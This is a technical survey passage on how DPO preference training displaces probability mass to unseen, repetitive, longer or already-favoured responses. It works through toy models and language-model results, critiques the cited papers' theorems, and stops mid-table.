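One DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$ seemed to leave a good deal of probability on the chosen path. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and got noisy curves, with different amounts of mass on unseen paths. They found similar noise with IPO and SLiC and attribute the variation to the many solutions the loss allows.

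The flat loss allows different outcomes, but the runs probably diverged because each network began with different random weights. Gradient descent from the same starting point on the same data would give the same outcome each time, and with a single pair there is no example order to vary. After fine-tuning, two networks can give the 27 paths almost the same probabilities but share parameters among the paths in different ways, so the same preference moves the mass to different places.

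Even in a world this small, one run therefore cannot establish where DPO moves probability mass, and one run per loss cannot show that DPO leaks less than IPO or SLiC. The four runs show that the destination varies, but they are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

### Eight prompts and eight responses

Xu and colleagues built a world with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. The policy was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without memory, that took the prompt's number and gave each response a probability. Every prompt had one best response. A randomly generated preference dataset was consistent with that ranking but covered only some of the response pairs for each prompt.

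DPO gave several uncovered responses more probability than the reference policy had. The probability of one rose from 0.11, slightly less than an even share among eight responses, to 0.23. Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model, another MLP, on the same data and ran PPO against it. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO gave them low probabilities and found the best policy.

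The explicit KL penalty, which Xu and colleagues credit, cannot be the whole explanation. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the odds between two responses always move towards the one with the higher reward. If the reward model had ranked an uncovered response above the best one, PPO would also have shifted the odds towards the uncovered response, unless training stopped early. The reward model must have overrated the uncovered responses but still ranked the best response first. The uncovered responses could then lose probability to the best response despite their inflated rewards.

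So the two networks seem to have generalised differently from the same comparisons. Because the runs in the tree varied so much, results from one random dataset are weak evidence that the networks would usually differ this way.

DPO was also more fragile than PPO in the same paper's language-model experiments. On the APPS programming problems, a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems within five attempts when the reference policy was the pretrained model. It solved 12.8% when the reference had first gone through SFT, which brought it closer to the preference data. PPO scored 13.8% from the pretrained model and 15.1% after SFT. On the harder CodeContest problems, DPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. These scores do not measure how much probability moved, since one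 wrong token can break a program.

### Ten responses, two of them unseen

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, tracked the probability mass over a much longer training run. Their world has four prompts and ten responses. Four responses are chosen, one for each prompt, four are rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. The policy is a three-layer MLP, which they first trained to reproduce starting probabilities they had set by hand.

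In the main experiment, the eight responses in the data each start with a probability of 0.12, which leaves 0.02 for each of the two unseen ones. Early in DPO training, the chosen responses gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later in the 2,000-pass run, the chosen responses decline too, and the unseen ones gain what both groups lose. The paper calls this the "dispersion effect on unseen responses". It is the last of the three properties in the title, after a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses and a gradual loss of the push that raises chosen ones.

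The paper's explanation starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi_w$ for the chosen response and $\pi_l$ for the rejected one:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one has a probability of one in a million, the derivative for the rejected response is 600,000 times as large as for the chosen one. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses. Because chosen responses often share tokens and patterns with rejected ones, their probability then falls too, and the lost mass disperses at random.

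But the imbalance comes from the choice of variable. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which are always equal in size. In the paper's appendix, the gradients on individual tokens are also of similar size for both responses. The paper describes reward models as free of the problem because their gradients balance, but that calculation differentiates with respect to the reward. DPO's gradients balance in the same way when differentiated with respect to the implicit reward. A reward model does differ from DPO in that its scores need not sum to one, so lowering one score does not have to raise another.

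Common tokens cannot explain the result in the toy world either, because its responses are ten separate outputs with no tokens. The interference must come from the hidden layers, which all prompts and responses use, and this is the same kind of cause as in the tree.

Yan and colleagues also compared on-policy data (responses the model itself would write) with off-policy data from elsewhere, giving on-policy responses a starting probability of 0.12 and off-policy ones 0.02. With both groups on-policy, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little mass dispersed, so they conclude that on-policy data makes DPO safer.

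The comparison is flawed because the ten probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the starting probabilities of the responses in the data raises those of the unseen ones. The two unseen responses together start with 4% of the mass when both groups are on-policy, 44% when only one is, and 84% when neither is. Part of the apparent benefit of on-policy data may therefore come from the unseen responses starting with less probability.

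For their language-model tests, they trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters for one pass over 5,826 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The on-policy solutions came from the 33B model. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were reference solutions from the dataset, and the rejected ones came from a weaker model, Qwen-7B. GPT-4 graded the results, giving full marks for a correct answer with correct working. The 13B model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before training, and the table gives its results afterwards.

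| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen, change in nats per token | Rejected, change in nats per token | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.05 | −0.06 | 37.1% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.05 | −0.31 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen-7B | +0.07 | −0.17 | 28.3% |
| Dataset | Qwen-7B | +0.09 | −0.12 | 26.8% |

The chosen responses lost probability only with fully on-policy data. That setting had shown the least trouble in the toy world, and it improved the model most. This model did worse the more probability the chosen responses gained. The 33B model followed that pattern less closely, but its chosen responses also lost probability only with fully on-policy data, by 0.003 nats per token, and it scored best in that setting.

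These results show that a fall in the probability of chosen responses is a poor sign of damage. They do not contradict the toy world outright, since chosen responses also become more likely early in its training and one pass over the data may never reach the later phase. They also leave the dispersion effect untested in language models, because Yan and colleagues measured only the responses in the preference pairs.

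Results from the proposed remedy give little support to the mechanism. If the rapid fall in the probability of rejected responses were the main problem, slowing it should help. But using a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response (0.08, against 0.1 for the chosen one) raised the share of full marks on the main mathematics test only from 29.9% to 30.1%, or about four problems out of 2,000.

### How far the small worlds resemble language models

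In the worlds of Xu and Yan, each prompt has one best response, with no paraphrases, so any mass that moves from it to an unseen response moves to a worse one. The tree has no rewards. These experiments can show that mass leaves the responses in the data, but not how often the displacement would be benign in a language model.

The preference pair also starts with a very different share of the mass in the toy than in a real language model. If the recurrent network had learned its three demonstrations perfectly, the two paths in the pair would have held two-thirds of the mass. Two long replies from a language model hold practically none, so in this respect a toy response is more like a token than a reply. Yan and colleagues suggest this reading too, partly because tokens recur many times in training while a whole reply appears only a few times. They describe their toy as a way to amplify effects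 that are weaker and harder to see in real training.

Later papers have mostly adapted these worlds to other questions instead of repeating the original tests. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) enlarges Xu's world to 40 prompts and 40 responses, but its data covers every response, so no unseen response can gain probability. Its annotators form three equal groups with different tastes. DPO favoured compromise responses over those with the highest average reward.

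*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses one prompt, three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter. If most of the comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1, DPO can favour the response worth 2 over the one worth 3 and lower the average reward. This can happen even when the data include all three responses, because a policy with one parameter cannot fit a comparison between two responses without also changing the probability of the third.

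Other tests follow a few selected answers in a real language model. *Stable Preference Optimization* uses the question "11 × 12 = ?". The chosen answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, but a third answer that the model already favoured also gained. This fits the three-response arithmetic, in which an unseen answer can gain even when the chosen one does not lose probability. Mouiche and Bahi score a fixed set of other texts before and after training, including unrelated responses and scrambled words. This method can detect gains only in the texts it scores.

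*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) checks the case of a single preference most directly, by taking one gradient step on one pair in a language model. The chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. Other responses barely changed, except for one similar in meaning to the chosen response, which gained noticeably. The paper's theory predicts no change for responses outside the data, but only because it treats each probability as independent and ignores the requirement that they sum to one.

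When Kim and colleagues took a step on a whole dataset instead, many of the chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which let the update for one pair change the probabilities of responses in another. A tree with a single preference has none of this interference.

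## Repeated tokens and longer text: mass that follows surface differences

When Rafailov and colleagues reran their tree experiment, the amount of mass on unseen paths varied between runs. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which is so simple that the preference pair alone determines where the mass goes. In this model, a response's probability depends only on how often each token occurs in it.

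### A model that only counts tokens

Each token $j$ in the vocabulary has one parameter, $\theta_j$. A response of $n$ tokens has the log-probability

$$\log \pi_\theta(y) = c(y)\cdot\theta - n\log\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$$

where $c(y)$ lists how many times each token occurs in $y$. In effect, the model draws every token from the same distribution, like the policy in the tree that ignored its position.

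Let $\Delta = c(y_w) - c(y_l)$ be the difference in token counts between the chosen and the rejected response. Fisch and colleagues assume that the two responses have the same length and that every parameter in $\theta$ starts at zero, so all tokens are equally likely at first. The normalising terms then cancel in the margin, and its gradient is $\Delta$. Every training step on the pair moves $\theta$ further in that direction, so $\theta = \tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ starts at zero and keeps growing.

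Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and d, the chosen response is "a b c" and the rejected one is "a b d". The token counts, chosen minus rejected, are $+1$ for c, $-1$ for d and zero for a and b. Training therefore raises the parameter of c by $\tau$, lowers that of d by $\tau$ and doesn't change those of a and b.

| $\tau$ | Margin (nats) | "a b c" (chosen) | "a b d" (rejected) | "c c c" (unseen) |
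|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.747 |

The model has learned to favor c, and "c c c" contains more of it than the chosen response does. By the last row, this string has three-quarters of the probability mass, though training is far from finished. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.44, and the gradient still has 71% of its initial strength.

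The chosen string, "a b c", first gains probability and then loses it. The slope of its log-probability in $\tau$ is $1 - 3(p_c - p_d)$, where $p_c$ and $p_d$ are the current probabilities of c and d. Its probability therefore rises until three-token strings contain, on average, one more c than d. This happens at $\tau = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, where its probability peaks at 2.2%. At $\tau \approx 1.44$, its probability is back at its starting value. It is then 18 times as probable as the rejected string, and "c c c" already has a probability of 28%.

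This early rise seems to contradict Proposition 2 of Fisch and colleagues, which they summarise by saying that the probability of preferred outputs plummets. But the proposition concerns an upper bound on that probability:

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(y_w) = \exp\big(c(y_w)\cdot\theta - n\max_j\theta_j\big)$$

The bound never rises during training and eventually forces the probability of "a b c" down, but it doesn't guarantee that every step lowers that probability. In the example, the bound equals $e^{-2\tau}$, so it starts at 1, which is 64 times the actual probability and leaves room for the probability to rise at first.

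Proposition 3 identifies the string that gains. Let $\hat y$ consist of $n$ copies of the token with the largest entry in $\Delta$. Then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_\theta(\hat y) = \tau k, \qquad k = c(y_w)\cdot\Delta - n\max_j\Delta_j \le 0$$

(The printed statement has probabilities on the left side, but the proof uses their logarithms.) In the example, $k = -2$, so "a b c" becomes $e^{-2\tau}$ times as probable as "c c c". This equals the bound in Proposition 2 because that bound is always the ratio of the chosen string's probability to the repeated string's. Both propositions therefore describe the same fact, that the repeated string gains probability relative to the chosen one, which can happen even when both become more probable.

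Proposition 2 omits an exception. Under the proposition, the bound falls strictly whenever the two responses differ in the counts of more than one token. If the chosen response is "c c c" and the rejected one is "c c d", they differ in two counts, but the bound stays at 1 because the chosen response is itself the repeated string. The chosen probability rises towards 1.

Fisch and colleagues conclude that similar pairs do the most damage. If two 100-word strings differ in a single word and the chosen one repeats no word, the chosen string loses 49.5 nats relative to the repeated string for each nat of margin. If the two strings share no words and neither repeats any, the chosen string loses nothing, because all its words gain equally. Stopping early is therefore a compromise, since similar pairs may begin to degrade before the model has learned much from dissimilar ones.

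### What happens when the model can see context

The bag-of-words model turns one preference about the third word into a preference about every word. If each context had its own logits instead, training would raise c only after "a b", the context the two responses share. At $\tau = 3$, "a b c" would have a probability of 0.057, approaching a limit of 0.0625, and "c c c" would still be at 0.016, so there would be no displacement.

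A real language model lies between these extremes. It can learn that c belongs after "a b", but the parameters that make c likely there also affect its predictions elsewhere. Unlike the bag-of-words model, it also starts with strong preferences about which word fits where. These differences matter because the bag-of-words model predicts endless repetition from ordinary training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the 100-word pair above, the repeated string would hold half the probability mass at a margin of about 32 nats. At that margin, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still pushes at 8% of its initial strength.

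Li and colleagues found something close to a bag-of-words term in real models. At each position, a language model computes a vector, the final hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Preference training shifted these vectors in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. A shift that is the same everywhere changes each token's logit by the same amount in every context, as $\theta$ does in the bag-of-words model.

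This shift barely changes the loss because it affects both responses similarly. In four runs that collapsed, it lowered the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7. In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B learned to rank four responses to driving situations and put the best one first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But 89% of the mass lost by the original model's tokens went to a single token, "textt", and 96% of the generated samples were degenerate.

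Li and colleagues intervened on the shift directly, which gives strong evidence that it causes the repetition. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model made the repeated token dominate on every test prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model, degenerate outputs fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

The winning token was not the one that best separated chosen from rejected responses. In the driving experiments, most winning tokens never occurred in the training text. Rare tokens often have unusually large rows in the output matrix, so the same shift raises their logits more. The winning tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the model's most likely tokens, so the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland suggest as a cause of repetition, does not explain these cases.

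Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this ranking loss, which averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. Ordinary DPO sums them instead, and it behaved very differently when Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. SimPO, the other method in the table, also averages over tokens but normally uses a larger $\beta$.

| Loss | Gap at which the push nearly stops (nats per token) | Degenerate samples, usual training | Degenerate samples, three times as long |
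|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 28% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

The second column gives the reason Li and colleagues propose. DPO's push nearly stops once the total margin reaches about 50 nats, which in this data could be spread over 182 tokens on average. Adding the reference policy to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. If their explanation is right, DPO's protection against collapse depends on response length. By the same formula, a five-token answer would have to gain 10 nats per token to reach the same margin.

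SimPO's low rate at the usual setting is also misleading, because the count covers only repetitive and nearly empty samples, and the SimPO models often produced strings of unrelated words instead. A separate reward model scored SimPO's output lower than the original model's on about nine prompts in ten, while it scored DPO's output higher than the original's on about two-thirds of prompts.

### Length as a surface difference

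The bag-of-words analysis assumes responses of equal length, but the responses in real preference pairs are rarely equally long. Annotators and judge models tend to favour longer answers, so a model can learn to favour length from almost any dataset. Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Park and colleagues that DPO-trained models write longer answers as training continues, but stop winning more comparisons after a certain point.

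To see how far length alone accounts for what DPO had learned, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled summaries for new prompts from each trained model and fitted the regression

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

The left side is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. They then compared $R^2$, the share of the left side's variation that length explains, across model sizes and training checkpoints. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more at every size when the KL budget was tight (a large $\beta$).

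They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move, falls back on simple features. The regression is suggestive but can't establish this. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and its average on a model's own samples is the KL divergence from the reference, which is positive, so longer samples tend to have larger log-ratios even if training changed only the tone. This could inflate the result for the smallest model, which moved furthest from the reference. It doesn't explain the effect of tight budgets well, though, because a policy that has barely moved tends to have small log-ratios per token.

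Rafailov and colleagues also tried a DPO loss with a length correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The resulting model won more comparisons once they adjusted for length, but performance still declined when the policy moved too far from the reference. Evidently, DPO can over-exploit features other than length.

The source of the preference labels can also affect output length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO on labels from a GPT-4o judge with DPO on labels from a cruder rule that prefers the larger model's response. Training on the judge's labels led to outputs about 200 characters longer on average. The paper suggests that the judge's known bias towards long answers is the cause, which is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that bias.

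*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) identifies the loss itself as another possible cause of verbosity. On 1,000 random pairs, the DPO loss was large when the chosen response was longer than the rejected one and small when it was shorter. The paper infers that DPO concentrates on the pairs with longer chosen responses, so the model learns to be verbose.

Likelihood displacement could produce this difference. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1 nats. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, its total log-probability has fallen by 10 nats more than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair is 1.31 and the factor that scales its gradient is 0.73. If the rejected response is 100 tokens longer, the loss is 0.31 and the factor is 0.27, a little over a third as large. Still, a high loss also means that the model hasn't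 fitted those pairs well, so the measurement alone does not show that outputs get longer.

The same arithmetic implies a different risk when the rejected responses are longer, because lowering the probability of every token then widens the margin, whatever the tokens are. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about a set of stories, then applied DPO with reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. On multiple-choice questions, the chosen answers averaged 61 words and the rejected ones 135, and the rejected answer was longer in 98% of pairs.

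| Model | Mean words | Median words | Answers in a valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 28 | 11 | 95.4% | 56.2% |
| DPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 15 | 5 | 97.1% | 54.6% |
| DPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 223 | 35 | 63.9% | 47.0% |

Nearly every preference pair favoured the shorter answer, and at the lower learning rate DPO shortened the answers. Doubling the rate made them eight times as long as before training, so this lengthening can't be an exaggeration of the preference in the data. A general fall in token probabilities would fit, since a drop of 0.1 nats per word in log-probability widens the average margin by 7.4 nats without training the model to write anything in particular instead. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not measure token probabilities, so this remains a guess.

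### Failing to stop

A language model ends a response by producing an end-of-sequence token. If it stops with probability $q$ after each sentence, its answers average $1/q$ sentences, so halving $q$ doubles their average length. A small change in this token's probability can therefore change the length of all the model's answers, much as a single parameter does in the bag-of-words model.

Yamamoto and Kawahara saw this happen in their variant of DPO, which reverses the preference when the rejected answer is factually correct. About two-thirds of their story pairs were reversed. Every chosen answer ended with the same short formula followed by the end token, so the reversed pairs taught the model not to stop there. In preliminary runs, the model repeated one sentence up to the length limit in most outputs. Leaving the end token out of the loss mostly fixed this, but 2.8% of outputs still ran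 to the limit at the best checkpoint and 14% at the end of training. In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, one answer repeated the same sentence 113 times.

These rates are for the reversed variant. Ordinary DPO showed a milder problem in the second experiment, where the reference answers were only about three words long. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers over 1,000 words rose from 0.0% to 1.9%. The median answer shrank from four words to three, but the mean rose from 6 to 40, and the answers over 1,000 words account for at least 19 of those 40 words. With Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E2B, the mean fell to three words. A failure that affects one answer in fifty can therefore be hidden in the mean length, and it doesn't show in the median.

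*TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on dialogue for autism therapy, directly measured the end token's probability at the end of reference replies and found it lower after DPO than in the fine-tuned model. In two sets of results, 10.4% and 13.5% of DPO's replies ran to 30 tokens or more, and the rates of repeated four-token sequences were 4.1% and 4.3%. The paper treats the low end-token probability as a warning of collapse, but these replies averaged under 20 tokens, so collapse was still mostly a risk. The paper also found that DPO changed the probabilities of tokens common to both responses more than the paper's own method did. In the bag-of-words model, the parameters of such tokens do not change.

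Several developers use DPO to remove repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) paired clean answers with rejected ones that repeated content 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and reports that DPO worked on all three kinds of repetition seen in deployment. The bag-of-words model would not have predicted this. In that model, if "a a b" is chosen over "a a a", the chosen string loses probability from the first step and the mass goes to "b b b", which is just as repetitive. A model that conditions on context can learn to avoid repetition whichever word is involved.

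Using DPO to reduce repetition can make outputs longer and less accurate. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that was converted to read text byte by byte and often repeated itself. Its developers applied a length-normalised form of DPO to 4,460 pairs that preferred clean samples to repetitive ones. The share of bad samples fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, and accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. An extra fine-tuning stage before DPO restored the accuracy.

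A smaller run on 218 pairs increased repetition, but it had failed to learn the preference. It ranked only 37.5% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. In the larger run, DPO reduced the fault that the pairs targeted, but output length also tripled, though the pairs were not meant to change it.

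## The response the model already favoured

DPO can also move probability to the output the model was already most likely to produce, which is harder to notice than repeated sentences or overlong answers. Ren and Sutherland found evidence of this after observing that every kind of response they tracked became less probable under DPO.

### The probe experiment

They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The training data was 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts they put together extra responses, 14 types in all, and followed the average log-probability of each type through training:

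- Reasonable answers to the prompt. These were the chosen response, the rejected response, the model's own answer before fine-tuning, and three rewordings each of the chosen and rejected responses. ChatGPT wrote two of each three, one that kept the meaning and one that kept the format but changed the meaning.
- Fluent English that does not answer the prompt, such as the chosen response to a different question, or a sentence about a purple cat dancing under the stars.
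- Word salad, such as the chosen response with its words in random order.

When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the chosen responses, the log-probability of those responses rose from about −130 to −90 nats. According to the main text, none of the tracked response types gained probability under DPO, though the appendix shows the chosen response rising briefly before it fell. The rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rewordings, then rewordings of the chosen response, then the chosen response. Shared parameters would produce this order, but they less easily explain why unrelated sentences also fell.

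The drop in the rewordings' probability doesn't rule out benign displacement, because each probe is a single string with negligible probability, and the model may have preferred paraphrases that nobody scored. ChatGPT's rewordings are also a doubtful sample, because Ren and Sutherland noticed that learning one ChatGPT-written response strongly affected the others, however different their meanings.

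One place to look for the missing probability is the token that ranked first at each position. Its log-probability, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight passes over the data. This was a larger increase than SFT produced for the chosen response.

This total measures how concentrated the model's next-token distributions are along a fixed text, not the log-probability of the model's most likely response. At each position, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the chosen response up to that point, and recorded the most likely next token. One of their prompts is about getting cigarette odour out of a room, and the chosen response begins "You mentioned something". The most likely token might be "I" at the start, "can" after "You", and "that" after "You mentioned". Together these make "I can that", which the model would almost never write. For a 100-token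 response, the rise in the total would take the typical (geometric mean) probability of the top token from 32% to 53%.

The measurement also reselects the top token each time, so the total can rise even where one token has overtaken another. At some positions the top token is the one in the chosen response, so its gains count too. The experiment therefore shows that the distributions became more peaked, which is weaker than showing that the mass moved to a rival answer.

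### One push on one softmax

Ren and Sutherland explain the concentration by the squeezing effect, which one can work through at a single position. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, and let $y$ be the rejected token. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1 - p_y$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ therefore changes the logits by

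$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most probable of these tokens gets the largest boost. The table shows what a step of size 1 does to a position with four possible tokens.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Push D down | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
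| Push A down | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Push D down and B up | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

When training pushes D down, D loses less than 4 percentage points of probability, but A, the response the model already favoured, gains nearly 11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, even though neither was marked as dispreferred in any training example.

For a small step, a token other than $y$ gains probability exactly when

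$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

When D is the rejected token, the right side is 0.385, and only A exceeds it. When A is the rejected token, the right side is negative, so B, C and D all gain. In a flat distribution the right side is zero, so again every token except the rejected one gains. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most probable of the remaining tokens always gains and that the rejected token always loses. They describe the behaviour of the other tokens as trends.

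Pushing down an unlikely token can have this much effect because the token's gradient does not shrink along with its probability. Suppose D had practically no probability, and its 5% were split among A, B and C in proportion to their own probabilities. The same step would still raise A from 0.63 to 0.72, with all of the gain coming from B and C. Ren and Sutherland saw the same effect in a 50-class logistic regression. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class gained and all the others fell, including some that had been fairly probable.

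This is a reason to worry about off-policy preference data. A rejected response from another model or a person is likely to contain many tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ depends only on the margin, so it does not weaken the push on a response just because that response was improbable from the start.

The calculation is not specific to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) attributes the effect to misapplied gradient ascent in general and extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also lowers the probability of some responses.

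### When the two pushes cancel

DPO never pushes a response down without pushing another one up. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, the upward push on $y_w$ changes every other logit by $-\eta p_i$, and the downward push on $y_l$ changes it by $+\eta p_i$. The sum is

$$\Delta z_{y_w} = +\eta, \qquad \Delta z_{y_l} = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_i = 0 \ \text{ for every other token}$$

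This is the update for separate logits from the example with three responses. The last row of the table shows the result when B is the chosen token and D is the rejected one. The favourite, A, drops from 60% to 43%, so there is no squeezing.

The effect therefore requires the two responses' contexts to differ, as they do in most pairs of long responses. Suppose "Yes, it is." is chosen over "Yes, I think so." Both responses begin with "Yes,", so the pushes on "it" and "I" cancel for all other tokens. The contexts differ after that. The push against "think" applies after "Yes, I", and the chosen response has no token in that context to offset it. Whichever token ranks first there, perhaps "believe", stands to gain probability.

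Similar contexts should still cancel in part. Suppose that training changes only the output matrix, that the hidden states at a chosen and a rejected position have unit length and cosine similarity $c$, and that both positions have the same next-token distribution. A step on both tokens then changes the logit of any third token by

$$+\eta(1-c)\,p_i \ \text{ at the rejected position}, \qquad -\eta(1-c)\,p_i \ \text{ at the chosen position}$$

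At $c = 1$ the cancellation is complete. As the contexts become less similar, probability mass concentrates after the rejected prefix and spreads out after the chosen one.

This calculation predicts the opposite of what Ren and Sutherland measured in the probe experiment, where probability concentrated along the chosen response. Real training could reverse the sign in several ways. After SFT on chosen responses, the chosen tokens may already be so probable that the push on them, of size $1 - p_{y_w}$, is weak, while the push against unlikely rejected tokens is close to full strength. Each position is also affected by the pushes from every other position and every other pair, and the hidden states themselves change. Ren and Sutherland say that the interaction between the two pushes is intricate and leave it to later work. The single-softmax calculation shows that a push against an unlikely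 token can concentrate probability, but not how much of the 50-nat rise this effect caused.

In a further experiment, all the tracked responses fell faster when DPO followed ten passes of SFT rather than one. Ren and Sutherland point out that longer SFT makes the distributions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, both of which should strengthen the squeeze. The result is equally consistent with the explanation in *From r to Q*.

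### A theorem about the most probable output

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, make the claim for whole responses. Their Theorem 2 considers one DPO step and the most probable output, $y^*$:

1. If the chosen response loses probability, the rejected one does too, and the mass flows primarily to $y^*$.
2. If the rejected response loses probability, the mass flows to the chosen response or to $y^*$, depending on their starting probabilities and on how similar the gradients are.

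The proof starts from the fact that all changes in probability must sum to zero. It then assumes that every output other than $y_w$, $y_l$ and $y^*$ has a probability near zero and a gradient unlike those of the pair, so that their changes are negligible. If both responses in the pair lose probability, $y^*$ is the only output left to receive it.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption, which may hold roughly for a prompt with a handful of short answers. For long replies, each of the other outputs has a probability near zero, but together they hold almost all the mass. Jian and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the most probable outputs, but this is rarely true of responses that another model wrote.

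The one-parameter model of apologies shows what can happen without the assumption. Suppose the chosen answer, with one apology, and the rejected answer, with two, each have a probability of 0.1. The favourite, with no apologies, has a probability of 0.5, and the curt answer has 0.3. If training lowers the parameter by a small amount $\epsilon$, the chosen answer loses $0.1\epsilon$, the rejected answer loses $0.2\epsilon$, and the curt answer gains $0.3\epsilon$, while the favourite stays at 0.5. All the displaced mass goes to the curt answer, the second most probable, because it differs most from the rejected answer in the trait that training changed.

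Corollary 2, a supporting result in the paper, also fails when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions, which is the condition for displacement. It states that the chosen response's change in probability is never below the rejected one's, but the inequality behind it reverses in that case. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.3, the rejected one has 0.01, and the rejected one's gradient points in the same direction as the chosen one's and is twice as long. The chosen response then loses 15 times as much probability as the rejected one, although its log-probability falls only half as far. The theorem's claim that the rejected response's probability also falls still holds, because it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality without the corollary.

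For the "11 × 12 = ?" test, Jian and colleagues drew 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used the five most probable correct responses as the chosen set and five incorrect ones as the rejected set, keeping $y^*$ out of both. The chosen answers gained probability, so the test bears only on the second case of the theorem and leaves the first, which concerns displacement, untested. They also tracked no outputs beyond these eleven, so the test cannot show that $y^*$ gained more than the rest. An output that resembled the correct answers could have gained probability for that reason alone.

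Another run in the paper did produce displacement. The chosen log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and the quantity $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ went from positive to negative, as the first-order analysis requires. This is good evidence about when a chosen response's probability starts to fall, but it doesn't show where the lost probability goes, because Jian and colleagues plotted only the two responses in the pair. The theorem also leaves out the case where the chosen response is already the most probable output, although its probability can fall in that case too.

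### Weakening the push against unlikely responses

If pushing down already unlikely responses causes the concentration, making those responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this with Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, then applied DPO as usual. The top-token total dropped at the start of DPO and finished lower than in the standard run. The probabilities of the other tracked responses also fell more slowly.

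Two AI judges then compared the answers of the two models to 1,000 test prompts. The figures are the modified model's win rates.

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
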